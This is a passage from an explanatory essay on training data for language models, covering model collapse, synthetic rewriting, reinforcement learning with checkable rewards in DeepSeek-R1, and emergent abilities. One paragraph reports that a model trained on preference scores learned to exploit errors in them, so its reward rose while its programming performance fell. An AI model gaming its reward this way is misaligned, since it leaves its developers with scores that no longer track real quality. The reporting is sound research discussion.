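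The models that kept all their data also had more of it, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the purely synthetic dataset grew at the same rate. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so quantity alone did not explain the difference. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose likely words more often, sped up the decline when new data replaced old. This supports the suspicion that beam search made the *Nature* result worse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were also synthetic.

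For linear regression, both outcomes have exact formulas. Suppose that a quantity y depends on d inputs through a fixed set of weights, plus noise with variance σ². A model estimates the weights from T examples. It then produces new values of y, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. If each batch replaces the last, the error after n generations is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

and grows without limit. If each batch joins the earlier ones, the error is

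σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When the i-th batch arrives, it makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the estimated weights 1/i as much as it would alone. Squaring this gives the 1/i² terms in brackets, whose sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

So the error never rises more than 64.5 per cent above that of the first model, even though the real data shrink to a tiny fraction of the total. The table shows an example with 100 inputs, 1,101 examples per batch and a noise variance of 1. The last column gives the error if every batch had been real.

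| Generation | Synthetic data replace the old | Synthetic data join the old | All data real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.146 | 0.0185 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.155 | 0.0092 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.163 | 0.0009 |

Keeping the old data stops the error from growing without limit, but the synthetic batches add nothing useful. After ten generations, the error from the mixed data is about 17 times the error from the same amount of real data. In this model, a developer would do better to train only on the first batch. The limit on the error refutes the claim that synthetic data must destroy a model, but the result offers no way to make up for a shortage of real data.

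The protection was also incomplete for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a small image generator on photographs of faces and added its output to the training set at each generation. The error still rose, though far more slowly than when the output replaced the earlier data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but lost glasses and accessories. Rare content can evidently fade even when the original photographs stay in the training set.

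### Why 1 per cent can count as collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that larger training sets then bring no further improvement. The study looked at a single round of training on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data rather than a chain of model generations.

The core of the result needs only a few lines. Let w be the true weights in a linear regression and w + δ the weights behind the synthetic data, so that δ is the systematic error of the model that produced them. Give the synthetic data a share p. With the same inputs in both sources and unlimited data, the regression settles on the average of the two sets of weights:

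(1 − p)w + p(w + δ) = w + pδ

The weights are off by pδ, so the squared error is proportional to p²δ². More data of the same mixture cannot reduce this error, because it comes from a consistent bias, not from noise. Only a smaller share of synthetic data (lower p) or better synthetic data (lower δ) can reduce it.

By the same formula, a synthetic share of 1 per cent gives a floor one ten-thousandth as high as purely synthetic data does. If training on synthetic data alone left a squared error of 0.1 in the example from the table, mixing in 1 per cent would leave 0.00001, and it would take about 10 million real examples to bring the ordinary error down to that level. Dohmatob and colleagues count this as strong collapse because the error stops falling, although the model has not collapsed in the usual sense of the word. At a share of 50 per cent, however, the floor is a quarter of the purely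 synthetic one, and the damage could be serious.

They also define synthetic data broadly, as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data used for testing. By this definition, a human translation or an old encyclopaedia would count as synthetic if the test consisted of modern web pages. Their theory depends on this mismatch, not on whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

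They also found that poor synthetic data harm larger models more, up to the point where the model's size matches the number of training examples. Beyond that point, greater size may reduce the harm but does not eliminate it. Language models usually have far fewer parameters than training tokens, so if the analogy with the simplified networks in the study holds, making most language models larger would make bad synthetic data more harmful.

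### What researchers mean by "collapse"

Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the error stays bounded, and Dohmatob and colleagues showed that it stops falling, which can both be true of the same model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of the dispute comes from such differences in what "model collapse" means. They found eight definitions in 28 publications. In three, a model collapses if its average error rises at all, rises catastrophically or grows without limit. In four others, it collapses if its output loses rare cases, merges distinct types, shrinks to almost no variety or contains things that never occur in real data. In the last, it collapses if extra data helps less than a scaling law predicts.

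In one example, two teams disagreed about whether the same chart showed model collapse. An image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed no collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

The 2023 preprint behind the *Nature* article has a similar problem. It defines collapse as the loss of rare content followed by convergence on a distribution unlike the original. But in its language experiment, perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues see no collapse there by the preprint's own definitions, only text that the original model would never have written. In the Gaussian proof, the distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean drifts, not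 because the variance shrinks.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic conditions, especially the deletion of all earlier data, and that developers can readily avoid them. They still regard the loss of rare content as a real threat. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on adding data, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the point about definitions doesn't depend on his position in the dispute, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also states that the field still lacks a general definition.

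The sense of "model collapse" most relevant to the data paradox is that adding synthetic data leaves a developer with a worse model than they would have had without it. None of the collapse experiments tested the kind of synthetic data that developers now most deliberately add to their training data.

### Rewriting human documents

In a closed loop, a model writes from what it has learned, and nothing restores what an earlier generation lost. Developers can instead have a model rewrite a human document. For example, the model might turn a sentence on the military origins of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, into a question and answer. Because the original text is in the prompt, the new version can keep a rare name or fact even if the model would never have produced it unprompted.

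The benefit of rephrased text depends on its share of the training data. In 2025, Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of web text and synthetic text from a 7-billion-parameter model. According to the summary by Roberts and colleagues, the best mixtures with rephrased text contained around 30 per cent of it. Training on rephrased text alone was worse than training on natural text alone. Fitted scaling laws also implied that, with a large enough model and corpus, training on the mixtures would reach a lower loss than training on natural text could at any scale.

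Kang and colleagues did not count the compute used to generate the text, but Roberts and colleagues included it in their study of October 2026. A rewriting model uses about two operations per parameter to read each token of the source and another two to write each token of the new version. Roberts and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so each rewritten token took 6.8 billion operations. Training a model of 150 million parameters on that token takes only 0.9 billion, so rewriting uses more than seven times as much compute as training at that scale. For a model of 22 billion parameters, rewriting adds only about 5 per cent to the compute needed to train on the token. This helps to explain why the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32 per cent at 10^22.

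To test the prediction, they trained models with 22 billion parameters on mixtures containing 0, 32, 50 and 100 per cent rewritten text. The model with 32 per cent had the lowest loss on Paloma, a test set drawn from 16 sources, at 0.983 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.061 for the model trained on natural text alone. It also predicted 10 of the 16 sources better than the rewriting model did, with about a tenth of that model's training compute, so the rewriter's quality did not set an upper limit on the quality of a model trained on its text.

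The gain was very uneven. About a third of it came from a single collection of program code, a subject that the natural text barely covered and on which the rewriting model had trained extensively. The improvement was about 1 per cent on Wikipedia and newspaper text, and the mixture was marginally worse on two web collections. For mathematics and code, the best share of rewritten text eventually reached 100 per cent, probably because the rewriting model passed on knowledge from its own training data. In such cases rewriting fills a gap in coverage, but only because the rewriting model had already been trained on the missing material. Prediction of a collection of African American English tweets also improved, from 2.591 to 2.453 bits per byte, whereas one would expect it to worsen if the rewritten text were displacing minority dialects.

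How text is rewritten matters more than the size of the model rewriting it, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* by Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026). They generated over a trillion tokens and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. Their standard mixture was half rewritten text and half original web pages, both from a high-quality part of FineWeb, an open web corpus. The table gives average scores over 12 benchmarks.

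| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-quality FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |
| DCLM, the best of the natural web corpora they tested | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewritten as lists of questions and answers | 14.45 |
| Half rewritten as tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as mathematics problems with solutions | 15.31 |

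Pages rewritten as mathematics problems by a 1-billion-parameter model produced the score of 15.31 in the table, while pages rewritten by a 27-billion-parameter model produced 14.76. A 270-million-parameter model was too weak. A larger rewriter should help more if rewriting mainly passes on the rewriter's knowledge, so this result suggests that much of the gain comes from the new format. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format of the tests, many of which consist of questions. All the scores are low, as expected for small models with little training, and the ranking of formats might change at larger scale.

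Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tried to keep outside knowledge out of the rewritten text. They gave models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Two other models rewrote the documents, one changing the wording and the other the format. Yu and Xiong trained these rewriters with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for writing well, staying faithful to the source and producing text that would help the model under training. Whenever that model stopped improving, they updated the rewriters and produced another set of rewrites, keeping the human documents and all the earlier rewrites.

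They estimate that this was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much unique text as simple repetition. At the two larger sizes, the models scored better than models trained on the corresponding amount of unique human text. Yu and Xiong caution that this last comparison is uneven because some outside information got in. The rewriters started from an existing model with 1 billion parameters, and the reward for usefulness relied on a separate collection of instruction tasks. The human text amounted to at most 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of a commercial corpus.

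Roberts and colleagues came closer to testing rewriting without outside help. They trained the rewriting model on the same 5 billion tokens of human text as the final model, and made the two models the same size. The only outside material was a set of 1,000 documents, rewritten by a stronger model, that they used to teach the rewriter to follow instructions. Mixtures with rewritten text beat the best result from human text alone at every model size up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13 per cent with compute for three passes over the human text to 71 per cent with compute for 24. On question-answering tests, however, human text alone remained slightly better up to the equivalent of six passes. Rewriting helped most where repeating the human text had begun to cause overfitting, which suggests that it works partly by stopping the model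 from memorising exact wording.

These gains appear to contradict the floor that Dohmatob and colleagues derived, but their theory assumes that the real training data match the test exactly. Under that assumption, any departure from the real data does harm. Web text is a poor match for most things that developers want a model to do, and rewriting can bring the training data closer to the target. Roberts and colleagues build this into their scaling law by replacing the constant E of the Chinchilla law with a term that depends on the share R of rewritten text:

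E(R) = E₀ − a·ln(1 − (1 − b)R) − c·ln(g + (1 − g)R)

Here a, b, c and g are fitted constants. The term with a and b grows as rewritten text displaces natural text, and the term with c and g shrinks as the model sees more rewritten text. The best share of rewritten text is where the two effects balance. Synthetic text can thus lower the floor up to some share and raise it beyond that. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, by contrast, a derived token can never be worth more than a fresh one. The paper projected that paraphrasing would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters, but the 22-billion-parameter result goes against this.

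Rewriting also has limits. Roberts and colleagues found smaller gains when the natural text came from DCLM, a stronger corpus, so developers with the best human data probably have the least to gain. They also describe a 2025 study of synthetic mathematics text in which the benefit levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. None of these experiments ran for many generations of models, with each model trained on text the previous one had rewritten. Losses could still build up if each rewrite left out some detail and developers later discarded the original documents.

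### Machine-written text on the web

Developers choose how much rewritten text to use, but they have less control over the machine-written text that a web crawl collects. The evidence on machine translation that López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente cite comes from Thompson and colleagues, who in 2024 found machine-translated text across many languages and subjects. Chatbots have since added more machine-written text to the web. The total share is hard to measure because, as Shumailov and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to track language models' output at scale. A detector that judges by style will miss fluent machine text and mistake some human writing for it, so any estimate depends heavily on the detector.

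The collapse experiments still give some idea of how much machine text would matter. Web crawls accumulate over time, so they resemble the experiments that kept the old data more than those that replaced it. Machine text would make up half of such an archive only if machines added as much text as the archive already held. In the regression model of Dohmatob and colleagues, a 10 per cent share of synthetic data produces an error floor 1 per cent as high as that of purely synthetic data, and a 50 per cent share produces one 25 per cent as high. The regression results are only a rough guide to language models, but they show that the harm rises faster than the share, and that halving the systematic errors in the machine text reduces the harm as much as halving its share.

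Averages for the whole web can hide much worse conditions in parts of it. An amount of machine translation that would be a tiny share of English pages could outweigh all human writing in a language with few speakers online. If the translations also repeat the same errors, a model would have too little human text to correct them. The fourth premise is most plausible in such languages, but it is also plausible for a narrow subject on which most new pages copy one another, or for a developer who trains each model mainly on the unfiltered output of the last. It fails when developers carefully rewrite human documents and keep the originals in the training set, at least at the scales and over the few rounds that researchers have tried.

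Filtering can reduce both the amount of machine text and its errors. DeepSeek did this directly by removing poor machine translations and output from weaker models. General quality filters are less suited to this because they select well-written, informative text, so a fluent but false machine-written article may pass. For tasks with checkable answers, a program can discard wrong solutions before training, but most of what people write about can't be checked this way.

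A simpler method is to use only old text. Roberts and colleagues kept only documents from web archive files dated before 2023, to reduce machine-written text in their natural data. That works well for an experiment, but a commercial model also needs data about later events, so its developer must collect and sort some newer pages. Shumailov and colleagues expect an advantage for companies that collected their data before machine text became common. Public archives such as Common Crawl weaken this advantage, because a newcomer can still download the older crawls.

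## Training on tasks whose answers can be checked

In mathematics and programming, developers can filter machine-written text by checking its answers, which is a stronger filter than its date or style. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against a set of tests. Developers can have a model write many solutions, keep the ones that pass and train on them as ordinary text, a method known as rejection sampling. They can also use the result of the check as a reward and train the model to earn more of it, which is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

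When a model trains on tasks whose answers can be checked, it writes the training text itself, and people supply only the problems and a way to check the answers. The check corrects at least the errors that change the final answer, whereas nothing corrected the errors that one model passed on to the next in the experiments that led to model collapse.

### One round of training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents the best-known case. DeepSeek created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by taking a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and training it on questions with checkable answers without showing it any worked solutions. Each training step went as follows.

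1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, drawing its tokens at random so that the answers differed.
2. A program marked every answer, giving 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. It gave a separate reward for laying out the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
3. The training algorithm compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question.
4. It adjusted the parameters to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

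The size of the adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

A = (r − m)/s

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 answers and s is their standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a correct answer has more influence on the update when correct answers are rare. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The algorithm also caps the effect of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

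A shortage of human text hardly matters at this stage, because the training uses so little of it. Over 10,400 steps, the model generated about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning questions for this kind of training. The 26,000 mathematics questions among them average 122 tokens each, or about 3 million tokens in all, while the base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

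R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. R1-Zero scored 88.1 per cent on a Chinese olympiad held after the base model's data cut-off, so leaked answers can't explain all of the gain. The training cost about $202,000 at rental prices, not counting the base model.

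The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and later added a round of rejection sampling. According to the updated survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the answers selected this way and the non-reasoning material came to about 800,000 examples.

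### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

A question teaches the model something only if at least one of its attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
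| 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 23% | 64% |

With 64 attempts at a question, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer to learn from, while a model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time usually won't produce any. The weaker model would need about 3,300 attempts per question to have the same chance, which takes some 50 times the compute. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning cannot improve a base model that never produces a correct answer, because there is no reward signal.

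In practice the limit is less strict, because questions are related. Practice on easy problems can raise a model's success rate on harder ones from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent, and the model then begins to earn rewards on the harder ones too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a planned curriculum as a way past the limits of the base model.

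### New abilities or sharper ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. If it only improves reliability, it cannot add skills missing from the pre-training corpus, and the data paradox would still apply to them.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models and trained models many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. In one experiment they trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics questions and tested it on those and 821 others. The table gives the percentage solved.

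| Training steps | Practised questions, 1 attempt | Practised questions, 256 attempts | New questions, 1 attempt | New questions, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the model's first-attempt success rate on new questions, but the base model solved more of them when both had 256 attempts. After step 150, most further gains were on the training questions. The fall at 256 attempts resembles the loss of rare content in early model collapse, but it has a different cause. The reward favours solutions the model already finds often, so unusual ones become even rarer.

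Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on several other mathematics, programming and visual benchmarks. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of those.

The narrowing is less certain than the lack of expansion. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms. On the new questions, with 256 attempts at each, the models trained with three of the algorithms matched the base model or did very slightly better. The largest gain was 0.6 percentage points, or about five questions.

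With so many attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1 per cent of the time, and by the table above, 1,024 guesses would include the right answer 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues removed questions that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the pattern remained. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of the remaining questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six clear cases, and the trained model had one for four of six.

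Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. In this comparison, new data extended what the model could do, while training the model on its own rewarded attempts did not. But the teacher was a much larger model that had gone through reinforcement learning, so the new data came partly from the method under dispute.

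The main reply, made in 2025 under the name ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), is that the training runs in such comparisons were too short. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate report on long training, started from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's scores rose by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in coding and 54.8 per cent in logic puzzles. These gains show that long training can keep raising scores, but sharpening alone could produce them. Only a comparison that allows many attempts per problem can show whether the model gained new abilities.

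*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found evidence for both sides. It examined 29 school-level word problems that a small base model got wrong and its trained version got right. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. This was not a hard test of the base model's limits, because it already solved the problems in 23.5 per cent of single attempts on average. However, when training continued for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent even on a lenient count. The paper describes this as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

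The evidence so far favours sharpening, at least for training runs of ordinary length on models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are far smaller than R1-Zero. But sharpening can matter a great deal in practice. A user who cannot check the answers gets no benefit from one correct answer among 256. Reliability also compounds over long tasks. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step task in about 0.1 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes it in 35 per cent. A trained model may therefore show no new ability at any single step when tested over many attempts, and still complete tasks that its base model would almost never finish.

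### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek also reported what amounts to emergence during training. Partway through solving an equation, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps, which nobody had taught it to do. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as a distinct change in the model's reasoning.

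A higher limit on answer length might also explain the timing. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both length and accuracy jumped. A higher limit gives a model more opportunity to reconsider. The use of a wider set of reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold over the run, but gradually.

R1-Zero's self-reflection was not new either. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero, and found that it already produced a fair number of self-reflections, with words such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. They also found a flaw in the usual form of the training algorithm that may account for some of the growth in answer length. The algorithm divides the penalty for a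 wrong answer by the answer's length, which favours longer wrong answers. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in one of 100 tokens.

Yue and colleagues give an example of self-correction from another base model. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible and starts again. After another failed attempt, it reaches the correct answer, 73. But its final calculation uses 1,924 where the sum is 2,024, and subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905, so the two errors cancel out. The model did correct itself, but it reached the right answer partly by luck. A program that marks only the final answer would have rewarded the faulty arithmetic along with the self-correction.

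The habit of writing "wait" seems to come from training data. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, studied 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs the word remained almost absent, and no similar expression took its place. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every training stage, "wait" went from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per 1,000 tokens during a late stage of pre-training, when the developers added examples of written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate to a peak of 17. These results identify the training stage at which the word became common, but not the particular documents responsible.

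DeepSeek's base model may have learned the habit in the same way. DeepSeek says that some web pages in the pre-training corpus contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not deliberately add synthetic data. R1-Zero's apparently spontaneous reasoning may therefore come partly from these answers.

This case weakens one part of the argument about undetected abilities. A test of 500 questions was enough to find self-correction already in the base model, although the ability had appeared to arise suddenly and without warning. But researchers had to know what to look for, and Liu and colleagues ran their test only after DeepSeek had reported the behaviour.

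### Work that a program cannot mark

Checkable rewards work well only where a program can mark the result reliably. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts mathematics and code, which have verifiable answers, with human reading preferences, which are subjective. DeepSeek still left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but most mathematicians write in ordinary prose. DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess would be rewarded 12.5 to 25 per cent of the time.

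For writing and general helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and used its scores as rewards. The model trained on these rewards learned to exploit errors in the scores. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

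Training on checkable tasks might still improve other work, but in R1 it did so only slightly. During the reasoning stage, the AIME score rose from 59.0 to 74.0 per cent. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following in which another model judges the answers, rose only from 50.1 to 55.8, and the score on ArenaHard, a similar test, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The large gains on both tests came later, when DeepSeek added general data and preference rewards. Forethought also considers transfer from reinforcement learning fairly limited. If transfer remains limited, developers may have to build separate training tasks for most parts of a job as varied as AI research.

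For such jobs, developers build training environments, simulated workplaces where a model takes actions and software scores the outcome. Someone who knows the job has to design the tasks and decide what counts as success. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for leading AI developers, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that a lack of experts severely limits this work. One of his projects, which trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, needs people skilled at attacking AI systems, and only a limited number are available to hire. He warns that building environments too quickly produces "slop". McIntyre has a commercial interest in presenting environments as hard to make, but he also has direct experience of the shortage.

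Some knowledge may be impossible to turn into a training task. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, points to skills that people learn by experience and cannot fully explain, such as judging which research ideas are promising or running a chip factory. He doubts that recordings of people at work would be enough, even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Both are making predictions about future methods and offer no measurements to support them.

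Speed is another problem for physical tasks. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours of playing against itself because a computer can play and score a game almost instantly. A self-driving car also gets feedback from its surroundings, but safety and practical constraints limit how fast its developers can test each change.

### The human-quality ceiling

Environments and demonstrations built by experts extend coverage, but their quality also matters. Forethought uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the level of the best data that developers could easily derive from human expertise or from things people have built. A skilled student's worked solution is below this ceiling. An expert's careful demonstration of how to design an experiment is roughly at it, and so is an environment in which a model must rebuild a complex piece of real software.

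Developers have so far improved data mostly by moving closer to this ceiling, filtering out poor text and increasingly paying specialists instead of general crowd workers. Above the ceiling there are no examples to copy, so a model would have to think for longer to produce better demonstrations than any in its training data, or build environments that teach it to write better software than any that exists. Forethought expects this to be harder and to slow progress, but not to stop it.

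Its main reason for thinking progress can continue is that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible. Similarly, an expert can write tests for a program they could not have written. According to Forethought, human experts already build environments that yield data above the ceiling.

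R1-Zero lends this some support, because it learned to solve contest problems without imitating human solutions. But people had already solved those problems and supplied the answers. To go beyond human knowledge, developers need problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions a program can check. Mathematics and software offer many of these. When checking requires expert judgement, it is easier than solving by a much smaller margin, and it may be no easier when the result takes years to arrive, as with a plan for running a company. A developer who uses another model to score the answers in such cases faces the same problem that DeepSeek had with its preference scores.

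Nobody has measured how much harder it is to improve data above the ceiling. Forethought notes that data in many areas have been approaching the ceiling for some time. It thinks AI software has plausibly kept improving at the same rate in those areas, and that if so, the effect is probably small.

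## What an emergent ability is, and whether the jump lies in the metric

The dispute over R1-Zero's "aha moment" repeated an older one about model size. In 2022, researchers reported that language models gain some abilities abruptly as they grow. A year later, critics replied that the abruptness came from how researchers scored the tests. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente rely on the 2022 reports for the second premise of their detection argument.

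### From physics to language models

The physicist Philip Anderson popularized the idea of emergence with his 1972 essay "More Is Different". He argued that nobody can understand a large collection of particles by extrapolating from a few of them, because new properties appear at each level of complexity. Chemistry obeys the laws of physics, but chemists need concepts that particle physics does not supply. Ten years later, John Hopfield suggested that useful computation, such as memory, could arise in the same way from many simple neurons. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) points out that emergence in Anderson's sense doesn't have to be sudden.

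Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of suddenness to the discussion in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They observed that a model's average loss falls smoothly with scale, while its performance on a particular task can jump without warning. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves. They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.

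The standard definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Citing Anderson, they describe emergence in general as a quantitative change in a system that changes its behaviour qualitatively. They call an ability of a language model emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and add that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. On a chart, performance stays close to random guessing up to some model size and then rises well above it. They also apply the term to techniques, such as a style of prompting that helps only large models.

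### Four properties under one name

The definition requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models, but people who call an ability emergent often also mean that it appeared sharply, that nobody predicted it, or that nobody intended it. An ability can have some of these four properties without the others. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites an earlier list of competing definitions, one of which requires only that nobody explicitly trained the model for the ability.

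Smaller models can lack an ability even when developers deliberately train for it. One team that Wei and colleagues cite trained models on tasks written as instructions, to teach the models to follow new instructions. The training reduced the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved it only at 68 billion.

An ability can appear suddenly and still be expected. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo produced sudden jumps in image models' scores by choosing scoring rules they expected to have that effect.

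A result can be unexpected without showing a new kind of ability. Chinchilla did better on MMLU than forecasters expected, but the older and larger Gopher could already answer most of the questions.

An unintended ability can grow gradually. Ganguli and colleagues found that language models trained to predict text could also serve as simple recommendation systems, and that larger models did this better.

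### The original evidence

The best-known cases involve models from 2020 to 2022. Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples, one from GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models with up to 175 billion parameters.

| Task | Models | Smaller versions | Larger versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions (guessing gives 25%) | Gopher | Under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
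| Writing programs that solve a given problem | Google models | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

Wei and colleagues collected many more, including a group from BIG-Bench, a set of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers. One of these tests combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. Scores on turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian rose at roughly similar sizes. Wei separately published a list of 137 abilities.

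Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how experts could misjudge what scale would do. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the problem might be its design, which reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google later got above chance with PaLM, which also reads in one direction, by increasing its size from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

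But the size at which an ability appears depends partly on how a model is trained and prompted, so an ability missing from some small models may be present in others. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add numbers of four or five digits. In another study, training models to write out their intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, stayed near it. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

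### How a metric can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues already suspected the metrics. A test that accepts only a perfect answer may hide steady progress, they wrote, and on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved with size even while the scores stayed close to random. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this suspicion into a mathematical model. (Rylan Schaeffer later also co-wrote the position paper on definitions of model collapse.)

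Suppose a model's loss on each digit of an answer is ℓ. The probability of getting one digit right is then p = e^(−ℓ). If errors on different digits are independent, the probability of getting all L digits right is

p^L = e^(−ℓL)

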